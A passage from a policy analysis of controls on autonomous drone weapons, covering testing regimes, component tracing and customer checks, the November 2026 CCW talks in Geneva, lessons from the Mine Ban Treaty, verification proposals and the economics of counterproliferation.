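Many officers would object that a drone design may be out of date within weeks, so a review that takes months approves a weapon that is no longer wanted, while soldiers go without a drone that might have protected them. The US counter-drone task force also has no patience for "slow-moving bureaucracy" because the threat changes so quickly, a spokesperson said in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026). *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the new command is meant to address an acquisition system that cannot keep pace with technology.

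Shared test ranges and common modules would remove much of the delay and cost. Suppose 20 integrators use the same guidance module. If each ran 3,000 trials, the total would be 60,000. If a state range ran the 3,000 trials once and each integrator then flew 100 with its own airframe and camera, the total would be 5,000, and the small firms would no longer have to pay for the main test. However, guidance software often has to be re-integrated with another maker's parts, so 100 flights may be too few for some combinations.

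NSPM-11 calls for an AI test range and standard test methods, but the range depends on funding from Congress. The proposed cut to the Pentagon's test office would make such a range harder to use well.

The buyer can also match the amount of testing to the risk. The American directive allows automated tools and simulation, which can check a small correction overnight. About 300 trials without a mistake show an error rate below 1 in 100. That might be enough for a module that a pilot aims at a tank in an empty field, but not for one that searches a town by itself. The need for speed in wartime is a good reason not to demand 3,000 new trials for every update. It is a weaker reason to skip a review when the list of targets changes from vehicles to people, because such changes should be far less frequent than other updates.

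### Buyers who do not ask

Contract terms only help if the buyer wants them. Armies have a military reason to want fewer mistakes, since a drone that hits a pile of debris is wasted. They have less reason to pay for tests that protect civilians on the enemy's side of the front. Russia and Ukraine have the same duty under Article 36, but no outsider can make Russia show that it reviewed the Molniya.

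Allies have more influence over Ukraine. The Pentagon paid for Auterion's 33,000 modules, and a government that pays for weapons can ask for test results before delivering them. The American directive leaves approval of transfers abroad to separate procedures on technology security and disclosure, so the senior review it requires would not automatically cover such a delivery.

Brigade workshops that build their own drones do not sign sales contracts, though their commanders could order the same tests. Buyers' demands cannot affect armed groups such as the Islamic State, because these groups do not buy through states.

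## Marking, tracing and customer checks for components

Rules for component sellers could affect armed groups that never sign defence contracts, because these groups still have to buy their parts. The rules could also affect the front companies that buy for Russian factories.

Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argued for rules of this kind in *Why we need to regulate non-state use of arms*, a 2022 article for the World Economic Forum. He saw no practical way to stop targeting software from spreading, so he wanted states to control the hardware. Makers of civilian drones would have to know who their customers are, and states would watch for people who buy parts in bulk or set up assembly lines. He saw no obvious way to stop a group from building a few autonomous weapons, but thought these would not be very different from a few remotely piloted ones. He wanted to prevent a swarm large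 enough to kill tens of thousands of people. Such a swarm needs thousands of parts, and large purchases are easier to notice than small ones.

Checks by drone makers would miss the many weapons that integrators build from loose parts, so the rules would have to cover the parts too.

### Four tools

Marking means putting an identifier on a part, such as a batch number or a unique serial number. Tracing means following a part through sales records to find out who bought it and where it left lawful trade. In a customer check, the seller verifies the buyer's identity and assesses whether the stated use makes sense. In a suspicious-order report, the seller tells the authorities about an order that doesn't fit the customer.

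Marking and tracing mostly help after somebody has used the weapon. A trace can prove that a certain distributor received a certain batch, but not that the distributor knew where the batch was going. Tracing can also prevent later sales if the maker then stops supplying that distributor. Customer checks and reports can stop a sale before it happens, but they prove less because a buyer may lie convincingly on a form, although a signed lie can still help a prosecutor.

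### Chemicals for home-made explosives

*Regulation (EU) 2019/1148 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019) requires customer checks for explosives precursors, ordinary chemicals that criminals can turn into explosives. Since February 2021, shops may not sell the most dangerous ones to the public above a set concentration, unless the country has a licensing scheme and the customer holds a licence.

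Businesses can still buy them. The seller must ask for proof of identity, the company's line of business and tax number, and the intended use, and then judge whether the use fits the business. A regular customer whose orders stay similar has to answer these questions only once a year. Sellers keep the answers for 18 months.

Sellers and online marketplaces must also report suspicious orders within 24 hours, both for these chemicals and for those on a second list, which the public may buy freely. Warning signs include a customer who cannot explain the intended use, wants an unusual quantity, refuses to show identification or insists on paying a large sum in cash.

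The checks and reports would work much the same way for edge computers. Concentration limits work for chemicals because a diluted product can serve a household while being much less useful to a bomb-maker. A similar limit on computing power would not work the same way, because a less powerful edge computer can still run terminal guidance.

It is hard to say how well the regulation works. In its preamble, the European Union admits that the 2013 version had "not adequately prevented criminals from acquiring explosives precursors". The European Commission's *Legislation on chemicals used in Home Made Explosives* (2025) lists attacks with home-made explosives in Paris, Brussels, Manchester, London and Lyon between 2015 and 2019, all under the earlier rules. The Commission had to evaluate the current rules by February 2026 and was still doing so in November 2025. According to Europalov's *Regelverk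 mot hjemmelaget sprengstoff (revisjonsforslag 2024)*, a Norwegian summary, it had already announced a revision to fix any shortcomings the evaluation found.

Governments send the Commission yearly counts of suspicious orders, but a rise could mean either that there were more bomb plots or that shopkeepers had become more alert.

### Serial numbers on guns

The United Nations' *International Instrument to Enable States to Identify and Trace* (2005) sets out how states should mark and trace small arms. Each new gun should carry a unique mark, normally the maker's name, the country and a serial number. The mark should be on a part that the gun cannot work without, such as the frame. States should make sure manufacturing records are kept for at least 30 years and all other records, including import and export records, for at least 20.

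Under the International Tracing Instrument, a state that finds an illicit gun can send its markings to another state and ask where the gun went. The other state should answer promptly, but it may refuse for reasons of national security or confidentiality, or to protect a criminal investigation. The instrument is a political commitment without legal force, and it does not cover ammunition, as Small Arms Survey's *Connecting the Dots* (2006) points out.

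Efforts to trace firearms have had modest results. *Measuring the scope and scale of illicit arms trafficking* (2025), by GI-TOC, a research network on organised crime, cites data from 14 countries where authorities could establish the illicit origin or context of only 28% of the firearms. Countries with high success rates had seized few guns, while some that had seized many traced few of them. *The International Tracing Instrument*, by UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, describes persistent problems with marking, record-keeping and information-sharing.

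Drones would be harder to trace than guns. A drone has no part equivalent to a gun's frame, because a workshop can replace almost any part. The edge computer comes closest, since it costs enough to justify a serial number and the autonomous functions depend on it. But a state that did not want to embarrass its exporters could refuse a tracing request for a computer on the same grounds as one for a rifle.

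### Declarations by chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires plants to declare their work with certain chemicals above set quantities. The treaty groups these chemicals into three schedules, according to their danger and their civilian uses. Schedule 3 covers those that industry uses in bulk. One of them is triethanolamine, a shampoo ingredient that can also be used to make a mustard gas, according to *Controlled Chemicals* by the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the treaty.

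A site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it, according to the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025). Above 200 tonnes, the OPCW may inspect the site. For the more dangerous chemicals in Schedule 2, declarations start at one kilogram, 100 kilograms or one tonne, depending on the chemical, and inspections start at ten times those amounts, according to a companion guide from the UK government.

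These thresholds exempt small users from the paperwork. They apply to a site's total for the year, so a company cannot avoid them by working in small batches. A similar rule for edge computers could require any company that buys more than 1,000 a year to declare what it did with them.

Unlike a large chemical plant, a drone workshop can move from one rented building to another in a day. Some materials are also too common to list, and cameras and small motors are about as common as chlorine. Chlorine is on none of the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules because so many industries need it, and the OPCW's investigators concluded that the Syrian air force dropped it on the town of Douma in 2018.

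### What investigators learned from wreckage

Most of the independent evidence on drone parts comes from Conflict Armament Research (CAR), a British organisation whose investigators photograph weapons where they find them and trace the markings. *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (Hayes, 2025), a study written with CAR, reports that CAR's teams had documented well over 12,000 components from Russian, Iranian and North Korean weapons since February 2022. CAR had sent manufacturers more than 1,500 trace requests, roughly one for every eight components.

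Parts can travel from the factory to the battlefield within months. Conflict Armament Research's *Understanding the Short Life Cycle of a Shahed UAV* (2023) describes a voltage converter that a Chinese company made between 9 and 15 January 2023. Ukrainian forces recovered it from an Iranian-made drone on 22 April. In about 14 weeks, the converter had been sold, shipped to Iran and built into a drone, which then went to Russia and on to Ukraine.

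Later sanctions do not seem to have added much to the time components take to reach weapons. *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* (Daly, 2026) describes a Ukrainian forensic analysis of a Geran-2 that killed a father and his 15-year-old daughter in Ivano-Frankivsk on 24 March 2026. One of its American chips dated from November 2025, less than five months earlier. Parts reached the Islamic State even faster in Iraq and Syria, where CAR found some in the group's possession only a month after their lawful sale to companies in the region (Military Times, *The Islamic State's supply chain for IEDs is fast, reliable*, 2016).

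At this speed, the next batch of drones has flown before a trace that takes several months is finished. The trace can still show which route the buyers use.

Tracing usually failed at the distributors. One European manufacturer told CAR that it mass-produced its relay without serial numbers, sold it through many distributors and could not trace later sales. In another case, CAR traced parts from North Korean missiles through a European maker and a Hong Kong distributor to three Chinese wholesalers. One had attended trade fairs with North Korea since at least 2009, but CAR could not document how the parts got from the wholesalers to the missile factory.

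Markings can also mislead. For *Ukraine war*, Oshuev and Berdnyk (2026) asked German companies about parts listed in War and Sanctions, an online database where Ukraine's military intelligence agency publishes the foreign components it finds. Bosch said a fuel pump listed under its name was not a Bosch product and might be a counterfeit. On the Geran in Ivano-Frankivsk, somebody had deliberately damaged many of the markings, and experts had to reconstruct them.

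Even incomplete traces can be useful when combined. According to Hayes, many of CAR's traces led to the same few large distributors, even though the parts came from different manufacturers. A government with limited staff could start with those distributors. Infineon, the chipmaker whose parts appear most often in the database's German section, told Oshuev and Berdnyk that it stops supplying a business partner when it gets reliable evidence of trade with Russia.

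It is harder to show that tracing has reduced the number of drones. A Ukrainian intelligence official told Oshuev and Berdnyk that in 2023 up to 80% of the components in some types of Shahed were American, and that up to 60% now come from China. Tracing and sanctions may have made American parts harder to get, but Russia replaced many of them.

### Two buyers of 2,000 computers

Suppose a company that makes crop-spraying drones orders 2,000 edge computers. In the same month, 20 people who are secretly working together order 100 each. If sellers have to report every order for more than 500, they report the company and miss all 20 people.

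A rule based on the customer's business would work better. The company can show its registration, its website and last year's drone sales. A private person who wants 100 computers has more to explain, even though the order is much smaller. The EU's check on precursors works this way, and a similar check would probably catch several of the 20 if the sellers took it seriously.

Extending the checks to smaller orders would also cause many more false alarms. Suppose sellers handle 10,000 orders for 100 or more computers a year, and ten of those orders are for weapons. A check that catches eight of the ten and wrongly flags 5% of the lawful orders will produce about 500 false alarms, or more than 60 for each weapons order it catches. If each report takes a day to investigate, three investigators could handle them all. But if the rule covered a million smaller orders, the same error rate would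 produce 50,000 false alarms and require more than 200 investigators. A threshold is therefore useful for limiting the number of checks, although it is a poor test of whether an order is suspicious.

Split orders are harder to detect if the 20 people buy from 20 different sellers. Each seller sees only one moderately odd order, and under the EU's rules each keeps its records to itself unless an inspector asks for them. The authorities would need a shared database of sales to connect the orders, and that database would hold the names of thousands of students and hobbyists.

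Anyone building a swarm still has to bring the parts together. Conflict Armament Research's *Red Flags and Choke Points* (2020) describes how this happened with the Islamic State's purchases. A British company run by one of the group's members ordered drone parts from North America and Germany and had them sent to a mobile phone shop in Şanlıurfa, a Turkish city near the Syrian border. An Istanbul luxury car rental firm paid the bill of more than $18,000 for another of the company's purchases. The family behind the phone shop also received other goods that ended up with the Islamic State, though Conflict Armament Research found no evidence that the family knew this.

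Either the delivery address or the payment could have led the seller to ask questions. CAR's study also shows how much tracing depends on ordinary bookkeeping. An Istanbul chemical distributor could not match drums from Islamic State workshops to customers because it had not recorded batch numbers. When it looked through its customer list, however, it noticed an unusually large order of six tonnes of an industrial chemical for a small phone shop.

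The crop-spraying company may be the more dangerous buyer. Viktor Winkler, a sanctions lawyer, told Oshuev and Berdnyk that criminals increasingly supply Russia through dummy companies in Germany. A dummy company with a good website and a plausible product would pass a check of its papers. A real company could put 1,500 of its computers in drones and sell the other 500.

Serial numbers would help here. An inspector could pick 20 numbers at random from the order and ask the company to account for those computers. If a quarter of the 2,000 were missing, the chance that all 20 in the sample were still there would be

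0.75^20 ≈ 0.003,

or about one in 300. If the company had diverted only 20 of its 2,000 computers, the sample would miss the diversion about 82% of the time. The audit also needs a government that will send the inspector, and farmers who can produce the drones they bought.

Second-hand sales weaken all these checks. A computer lasts for years and may have several owners, whereas a farmer uses up fertiliser within a season. A bankrupt robotics company may auction its stock, and a student may sell a board online after one course. The original seller's record names only the first buyer. Sellers would also have to keep records for much longer than the EU's 18 months. The European parts in the North Korean missiles left their maker in December 2017 and April 2021, and CAR found them in 2024. A 20-year requirement, like the one for small-arms records, would have covered them.

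### Who should do the checking

Hayes writes that manufacturers often have information that could expose a suspicious purchase, but distributors, who deal with the buyer, typically lack it. For example, a manufacturer might know that three distributors have received similar enquiries about the same unusual part. A duty to share such warnings would cost less than a full check of every customer.

The cost of checking customers matters because many parts are cheap. If a check takes $10 of an employee's time, it would add about 3% to the price of a $305 Jetson kit but cost 50 times as much as a single 20-cent transistor. Hayes notes that thorough checks are unattractive to companies that sell small quantities of cheap parts to many customers.

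Hayes proposes a broader catch-all control, starting with drone-related items, that would apply even if an exporter only had reason to suspect a forbidden use. This would give exporters a stronger reason to ask questions than the Common High Priority List, which creates no offence of its own. But the control would apply only in countries that adopt it, and Hayes acknowledges that a growing share of the parts comes from elsewhere.

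### Which parts are worth watching

Checks work best on parts that few civilians buy.

| Part | Ordinary buyers | What a seller might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Edge computers | Schools, hobbyists, robotics firms | A large order from a buyer with no matching business |
| Ordinary small cameras | Makers of phones, cars and doorbells | Almost nothing |
| Small drone motors | Hobbyists, makers of film and farm drones | A very large order, or a new buyer who wants a factory's whole output |
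| Explosives and detonators | Mines, quarries, demolition firms | Any buyer without a licence |

Civilian demand for transistors can hide a weapons programme very well. Ukrainian intelligence told Oshuev and Berdnyk that each Geran's control system contains eight to 12 German-made transistors. Russia would therefore need at most 480,000 a year to meet its annual target of 40,000 Geran-2 drones. Infineon produces about 30 billion chips a year, so even if it made all of those transistors, they would be about one in 60,000 of its products.

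Drone motors are closer to the other extreme. Ukraine was expected to build 4.5 million drones in 2025, which at four motors each would need 18 million motors, the yearly output of 15 factories like the Chinese one that TAF Drones lost to Russian buyers. The sellers probably know that much of their output goes to the war, so they would learn little from a customer check. But an order from a small workshop would look like one from a hobby club.

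Edge computers are in between. Purchases for a small weapons programme can go unnoticed among civilian sales, but a single order for 2,000 from an unknown company should attract attention. They are also the only part in the table closely connected to autonomy, since a remotely piloted drone needs a camera and motors just as much as an autonomous one does.

Explosives and detonators are the easiest parts to control because most countries already license the trade, and a student or a crop-spraying company has no reason to buy them. Those controls can still fail. The International Business Times reported that CAR had traced detonators and detonating cord in the Islamic State's supply chain to Indian companies.

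Stricter checks on detonators would probably do more than any rule on computers to keep armed groups from building swarms, which is Russell's aim. The checks would not affect the Molniya, because Russia's army gets its explosives from state factories.

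## What a treaty on autonomous weapons could require

A treaty could bind a state that runs its own weapons factories, as Russia does, but only if that state joins. It affects private firms indirectly, through national law. A government signs the treaty, and its parliament passes a law that applies to everyone under its jurisdiction, so a two-person workshop is as liable as a large arms company. Police and prosecutors then enforce the law. Britain, for example, passed the Landmines Act 1998 to carry out the international ban on antipersonnel mines. Anyone who makes such a mine in Britain faces up to 14 years in prison, and the act also applies to British citizens and companies abroad.

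A law banning production can cover more than an export control, because it applies before the firm has sold anything, at home or abroad. But the government that has to pass the law is often the firm's main customer.

### Geneva, November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the United Nations treaty that also sets the rules for self-destructing mines. New rules normally take the form of a protocol, and each state chooses whether to join it. The convention has five protocols, the newest from 2003. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any of them can block a decision.

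In October 2026 Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a binding protocol (Løvold 2026, *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*). Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee, then suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in 2027 and 15 in 2028. On 29 October a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, for the CCW to move to negotiations on "an instrument". The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel voted against (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

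The convention's Seventh Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November and ended before dawn on the 21st. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed on the last night. At about two in the morning, states were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions" under the draft. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

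The final document gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. The legal news service Jurist reports that states will decide only afterwards whether it becomes a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. That decision will again need consensus.

The United States wanted voluntary norms. According to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*, the United States and Russia prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, and the United States also sought flexibility in how the text deals with human judgement. Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers these weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador presided over the Geneva talks, called the outcome a "significant step forward". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate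 binding rules. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, said the diluted mandate would delay a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people.

Jurist describes the 98 states counted in Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* as "supporting or open to" a binding instrument, so some may not be firm supporters. In September, 76 states favoured moving to negotiations, 70 of them parties to the convention, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026). The larger figure of 163 comes from a vote on a resolution that left open whether the instrument should be binding. By any of these counts, most governments want more than they got in Geneva, but it is less clear how many would accept a ban on weapons they plan to buy.

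### What the draft text covers

The experts already have a draft to work from. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December 2025, sets out possible elements of an instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS). Most of its rules concern how armies use these weapons, but a few could affect their makers.

| Element of the December 2025 draft | Stage it covers | Likely effect on a small maker |
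|---|---|---|
| No use of weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, or whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit | Use | Indirect: an army should not want to buy such a weapon |
| States must not make, acquire, stockpile or transfer weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law | Production and transfer | A ban, but only on weapons with no lawful use |
| States should limit the types of target, duration, area and number of attacks | Use | Buyers may ask for these settings |
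| States should ensure that someone can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it disables itself | Use and design | Buyers may ask for an extra function |
| States should review major changes to how a weapon finds and attacks targets | Development and purchase | The firm may have to supply test results after an update |
| States must prevent and suppress violations by people under their jurisdiction | Every stage at which a rule applies | A basis for national criminal law |

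The rule in the second row would stop very little production, though it looks like a production ban. A drone that attacks any lorry it sees would be unlawful in a busy town, but an army might use it lawfully on a stretch of front where only military vehicles drive. Its maker could therefore argue that the weapon can comply with humanitarian law. A mine maker cannot use this argument because the mine ban forbids antipersonnel mines even where no civilian could step on one.

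The draft has no separate rule on components, guidance software or training data. It describes an autonomous weapon as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. The guidance module made by the software firm The Fourth Law contains no warhead, so by itself it would probably not count as an autonomous weapon. An integrator who fits it to an armed drone might produce one. The production clause would then cover the integrator but not the software firm, even though there are far fewer software firms and their work determines what the drone attacks. Negotiators could close this gap by also banning assistance in making a prohibited weapon, as the mine ban treaty does.

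The expert group adopted a final report in September 2026 that replaced this draft, and some of the changes matter for makers. Human Rights Watch says the United States and Russia, among others, insisted on weakening widely supported provisions. The final version dropped references to design, development, predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Human Rights Watch does not list the clause on manufacture and transfer among the losses, though Austria's delegate later complained of "important paragraphs deleted" without naming them. The mandate agreed in November may narrow the work further. The Swiss announcement, reproduced in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), describes an instrument to regulate the "use" of these weapons.

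A September change to the description of an autonomous weapon could bring more weapons under the rules. In an automatic United Nations transcript of the session's last day, the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explains that the new description depends on what a system "is capable of". He says the group rejected wording based on the weapon's purpose or primary function. The American directive instead defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do. A drone with a working autonomous mode would count under the Geneva description even if its army had promised never to switch that mode on.

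It is less clear whether a guidance module is "capable" of selecting targets if its maker will send the target-selection software only after delivery. A rule that counts the module as capable from the day of delivery might also cover almost any camera drone with a good enough computer. But if the module counts only once the software arrives, the maker can easily stay outside the rules until then.

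The chair also gave "specific group of targets" much the same meaning as the equivalent phrase in the American directive: a formation that the planners have identified themselves, not a whole class such as all tanks. It therefore remains unclear whether the propane tanks in Zaporizhzhia qualify. That depends on what the operators knew about the petrol station before the launch, which the drone's code might not show.

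The ICRC wants two additions that would settle some of these cases. A working paper summarised by ICRC (2026) recommends banning autonomous weapons "designed or used to target humans directly" and restricting the others to objects that are military by nature. The restriction would allow attacks on a tank but not on a petrol station, even one that fuels army vehicles, because a petrol station becomes a military objective only through its use. Because the ban covers design as well as use, national legislators could also apply it to a maker before anyone fires the weapon.

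### What the mine ban did to producers

The campaign against landmines faced a similar impasse in 1996, when the CCW's members agreed on self-destruct timers and other limits but not on a ban. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate outside the convention. They finished in little over a year, and 122 states signed the Mine Ban Treaty in Ottawa in December 1997. Løvold now expects supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons to leave the CCW too. Leaving would free them from the Russian and American vetoes, but neither country would be likely to join the treaty.

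Each party to the Mine Ban Treaty promises never to use, develop, produce, acquire, stockpile or transfer antipersonnel mines, or to help anyone else do so. Article 9 requires each party to prevent and suppress these activities by people or on territory under its control, including through criminal penalties. This duty led to Britain's Landmines Act. According to Landmine Monitor, the yearly survey published by the campaign against mines, roughly half of the parties passed a new law for this purpose. Many of the others decided that their existing laws were enough.

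More than 50 countries had made antipersonnel mines at some time. By the early 2020s Landmine Monitor listed only about a dozen as producers, some of them only because they hadn't ruled out production. Legal exports had almost stopped. The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty wasn't the only cause, since some countries had given up production earlier. But it also seems to have influenced governments that never signed it, such as the United States, which made no new antipersonnel mines for more than two decades after the treaty opened for signature.

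China, India, Pakistan and Russia also stayed out of the mine ban. The ban did not end production in workshops either. Armed groups in Myanmar, Colombia and elsewhere have kept making their own mines from ordinary materials, as the Islamic State did in Iraq and Syria. National criminal law applies to these groups, but the police cannot reach their workshops.

In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, became the first countries to give notice of withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty. The last of these notices took effect in February 2026. Officials in Finland and Lithuania told Reuters in July 2025 that they expected production of anti-personnel mines to begin the following year. Ukraine could not leave as quickly, because a withdrawal by a country at war takes effect only after the war ends. It instead announced that it was suspending the treaty, which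 the text does not provide for.

These withdrawals are a bad sign for a ban on autonomous drones. Poland and Lithuania are two of the three countries to which Ukrainian drone makers say they might move production. If the threat from Russia made these governments give up a ban they had observed for years, they are unlikely to accept a new one on a weapon that resists Russian jamming. A rule against leaving in wartime would make a treaty more durable, but it would also give a government that fears attack a reason not to join.

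Mines resemble cheap autonomous weapons in some ways. They cost little, factories make them in large numbers, and a small workshop can produce a crude version. They also kill civilians when soldiers use them carelessly. The Mine Ban Treaty shows that governments can outlaw a weapon with these features and that most of their arms makers will then stop producing it.

The comparison with antipersonnel mines is weaker on military value and ease of inspection. Many generals in 1997 thought they could manage without mines, whereas Ukraine's defence ministry wants AI on every drone at the front. Inspectors can also recognise mines, count them in a depot and watch soldiers blow them up. Autonomous targeting is software, so a state that promises to give it up can delete a file in front of an inspector and keep a copy.

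Some mines can also be switched between modes, though, much as a drone can be with software. A Claymore, a mine that fires steel balls in one direction, is legal under the treaty if a soldier sets it off by command. With a tripwire it is banned, because the victim sets it off. Some states that kept their Claymores got rid of the tripwire fuses. That worked because the banned mode needed a separate part, but a drone's autonomous mode often doesn't need one.

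### How to check who chose the target

An inspector who wants to know whether a drone selects its own targets has to examine its software. States are reluctant to allow that. In September Türkiye put on record that nothing in the expert group's report should require states to share source code or training data. Even if a state allowed an inspection, it would reveal only the software installed that day, and soldiers could install another version before the next flight.

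Battlefield evidence is also a weak guide to whether a weapon was autonomous. A mine leaves a crater and fragments that show what kind of weapon it was, but a lorry hit by an autonomous drone looks much like one hit by a piloted drone. Wreckage helps only if investigators can read the drone's memory, which a state can encrypt to hide how the drone was used.

The best-known proposal would put the burden on states to prove that a person was in control. In 2013 the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested that armies keep a record of every attack, with the picture the operator saw and the command the operator gave. The army would keep the record secret but immediately send its digital fingerprint to an international body. If somebody later questioned the attack, the body could request the record and check it against the fingerprint, which would not match a record invented later.

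This could work for terminal guidance even when the drone loses its link, because the pilot marks the target before the last stretch of flight and the pilot's own equipment can record it. An army that used autonomous weapons would have no genuine record of this kind to show.

Random checks would expose widespread cheating. Suppose 5% of an army's drone attacks had no human selection, and inspectors asked for the records of 100 attacks chosen at random. The chance that all 100 would have a valid record is

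0.95^100 ≈ 0.006,

or less than one in 160. If only one attack in 1,000 was autonomous, however, the same check would miss it about 90% of the time. The army could also create false records at the time of each attack, by having a soldier press a button for a target the drone had already chosen. And the inspectors need a complete list of attacks to choose from, which no army at war would willingly hand over. The scheme would therefore suit an allied army that wants to prove its good conduct better than an enemy that does not.

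Negotiators could instead restrict features and activities that outsiders can observe. A limit on how long a drone may wait beside a road would be fairly easy to check. A ban on advertising or exporting weapons that hunt people would be too, because sellers need to tell customers what their products do. These rules would not affect secret programmes, but small firms that sell openly would find them hard to evade.

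Some arms treaties have no inspectors. The Mine Ban Treaty relies mainly on yearly reports by its members and on outside researchers who collect evidence of mines and their victims. The 1972 ban on biological weapons also lacks inspectors, and the Soviet Union, which had helped to draft it, secretly ran a huge biological weapons programme for most of the next two decades. Autonomous targeting is closer to the case of biological weapons, because outsiders would struggle to detect violations. A ban without verification would probably still restrain companies that could lose their reputations and export licences, but an army that expected its enemy to cheat would have little reason to comply.

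### The case for existing law

Russia and the United States argue that existing law is enough. They have obvious reasons to resist new rules for weapons they are developing, but their argument should still be answered on its merits. Humanitarian law already forbids attacks on civilians, indiscriminate attacks, and attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. These prohibitions apply to any weapon, including one controlled by a neural network.

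Judging the drone attack that killed people in Zaporizhzhia does not require a definition of an autonomous weapon. If the petrol station served only civilians, the people who sent the drone there broke the law, whether a person or the drone selected the tank. If the station also fuelled army vehicles, whether the attack was lawful would depend on how much harm to people nearby the planners should have expected.

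Existing law also covers more parties than any new treaty is likely to. Its basic rules bind Russia, which would probably refuse to join a new treaty, and armed groups, which cannot join one. States can apply those rules today, without years of argument about what "capable" means.

Supporters of this view add that a ban could lead to more deaths. A transcript of the September 2026 preparatory meeting, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, records that Russia's delegate saw no "convincing arguments" for extra restrictions and said the weapons could reduce harm. The argument is reasonable, though Russia's record in Ukraine makes it hard to take from its delegate. A drone that attacks only armoured vehicles may endanger fewer civilians than an artillery barrage on the same road. That depends on how often the drone mistakes a tractor for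 a tank, and neither Russia nor anyone else has published good figures on this.

The usual reply is about who is responsible when a weapon makes a mistake. Humanitarian law places its duties on states and people. In den Bosch told Reuters in March, in an interview carried by ThePrint, that some governments see an accountability gap here. Suppose a commander sends an approved drone against tanks and it kills a family in a van. The commander did not intend the deaths, the programmer never saw the van, and a court would struggle to convict either of a war crime, though the state may still owe compensation. The same is true when a missile's steering fails, so the gap is not unique to AI. It matters more if such mistakes are frequent and nobody has a duty to measure them.

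Another reply is that the existing rules are too general to guide an army buying a new weapon. Russia wants each state to decide for itself what human control requires. Austria warned at the same meeting that a "myriad of national approaches" could undermine the law. A brigade might then consider it enough for an officer to name a city, while its allies insist that a pilot mark each vehicle. A non-binding text could narrow that difference if armies wrote it into their manuals, which is the strongest argument for the American preference for guidelines.

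The claim that existing law suffices is much less convincing when applied to the firms that make these weapons. Humanitarian law governs attacks, so it gives a national prosecutor almost nothing to use against a company that sells a module for hunting people. The company might be an accomplice if a customer later used the module to commit a war crime, but the prosecutor would have to prove both the crime and what the company knew. A national offence of making or selling such a module would apply before any attack. It would also be easier to prove than a general offence of making autonomous weapons, because the firm's advertising, training pictures and messages to customers would show that the module was meant to find people.

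## How much time controls can buy

A law against making modules that hunt people is easiest to enforce while the makers are few and have to advertise. As parts get cheaper and makers more numerous, enforcement gets harder. Critics of controls on cheap technology expect them all to fail eventually, for these reasons:

1. The cost of the technology keeps falling.
2. As it falls, more states, firms and armed groups find the technology worth having.
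3. The more of them there are, the more it costs to keep the technology from the ones who should not have it.
4. Governments will spend only a limited amount on enforcement.
5. At some point enforcement costs more than that, and the control breaks down.

*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, models this process for AI in general. Each actor in the model weighs what an AI capability is worth against the cost of getting it. Once a leading developer has shown that a capability is possible, copying it becomes cheaper because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. More actors then want the capability, but governments may not be willing to let more of them have it. A control can therefore weaken even if nobody changes it.

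In the model, a control regime fails only if three conditions hold at once, and policy can influence two of them. Sytsma recommends enforcement methods whose costs grow slowly as the number of actors rises. Checking the records of a few large distributors comes closer to this than inspecting drone workshops. Twice as many workshops need twice as many visits, but many new workshops will buy from the same distributors.

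Export controls and similar tools raise the cost of getting a capability, but if that cost keeps falling, the decline eventually cancels out the increase. Sytsma therefore expects such tools to delay the spread of a capability but doubts that they can contain it permanently. Wessner (2026), in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, similarly concludes that semiconductor controls can delay China's progress but cannot secure a lasting American lead.

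### How well the argument fits drones

Terminal guidance is already so cheap that its price has little further to fall. A TFL-1 module adds perhaps a tenth to the cost of a drone, and halving that would attract few new buyers. But no army can yet count on drones to work by themselves on a crowded battlefield, so controls could still delay that kind of autonomy. GovAI's *General-Purpose AI and the Future of Drone Autonomy in Contested Environments* explains that a drone's own computer can run only small models with narrower abilities. The most capable models will probably need outside computing power, which the drone would have to reach over a link that the enemy can jam.

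The second premise is weaker than it looks, because price is not the only obstacle for buyers. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) identifies eight bottlenecks in the adoption of autonomous drones by the American armed forces, the best-funded in the world. RUSI's *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024) adds that autonomous weapons must offer an army some advantage over the weapons it already has, and that advanced conventional weapons often still do better.

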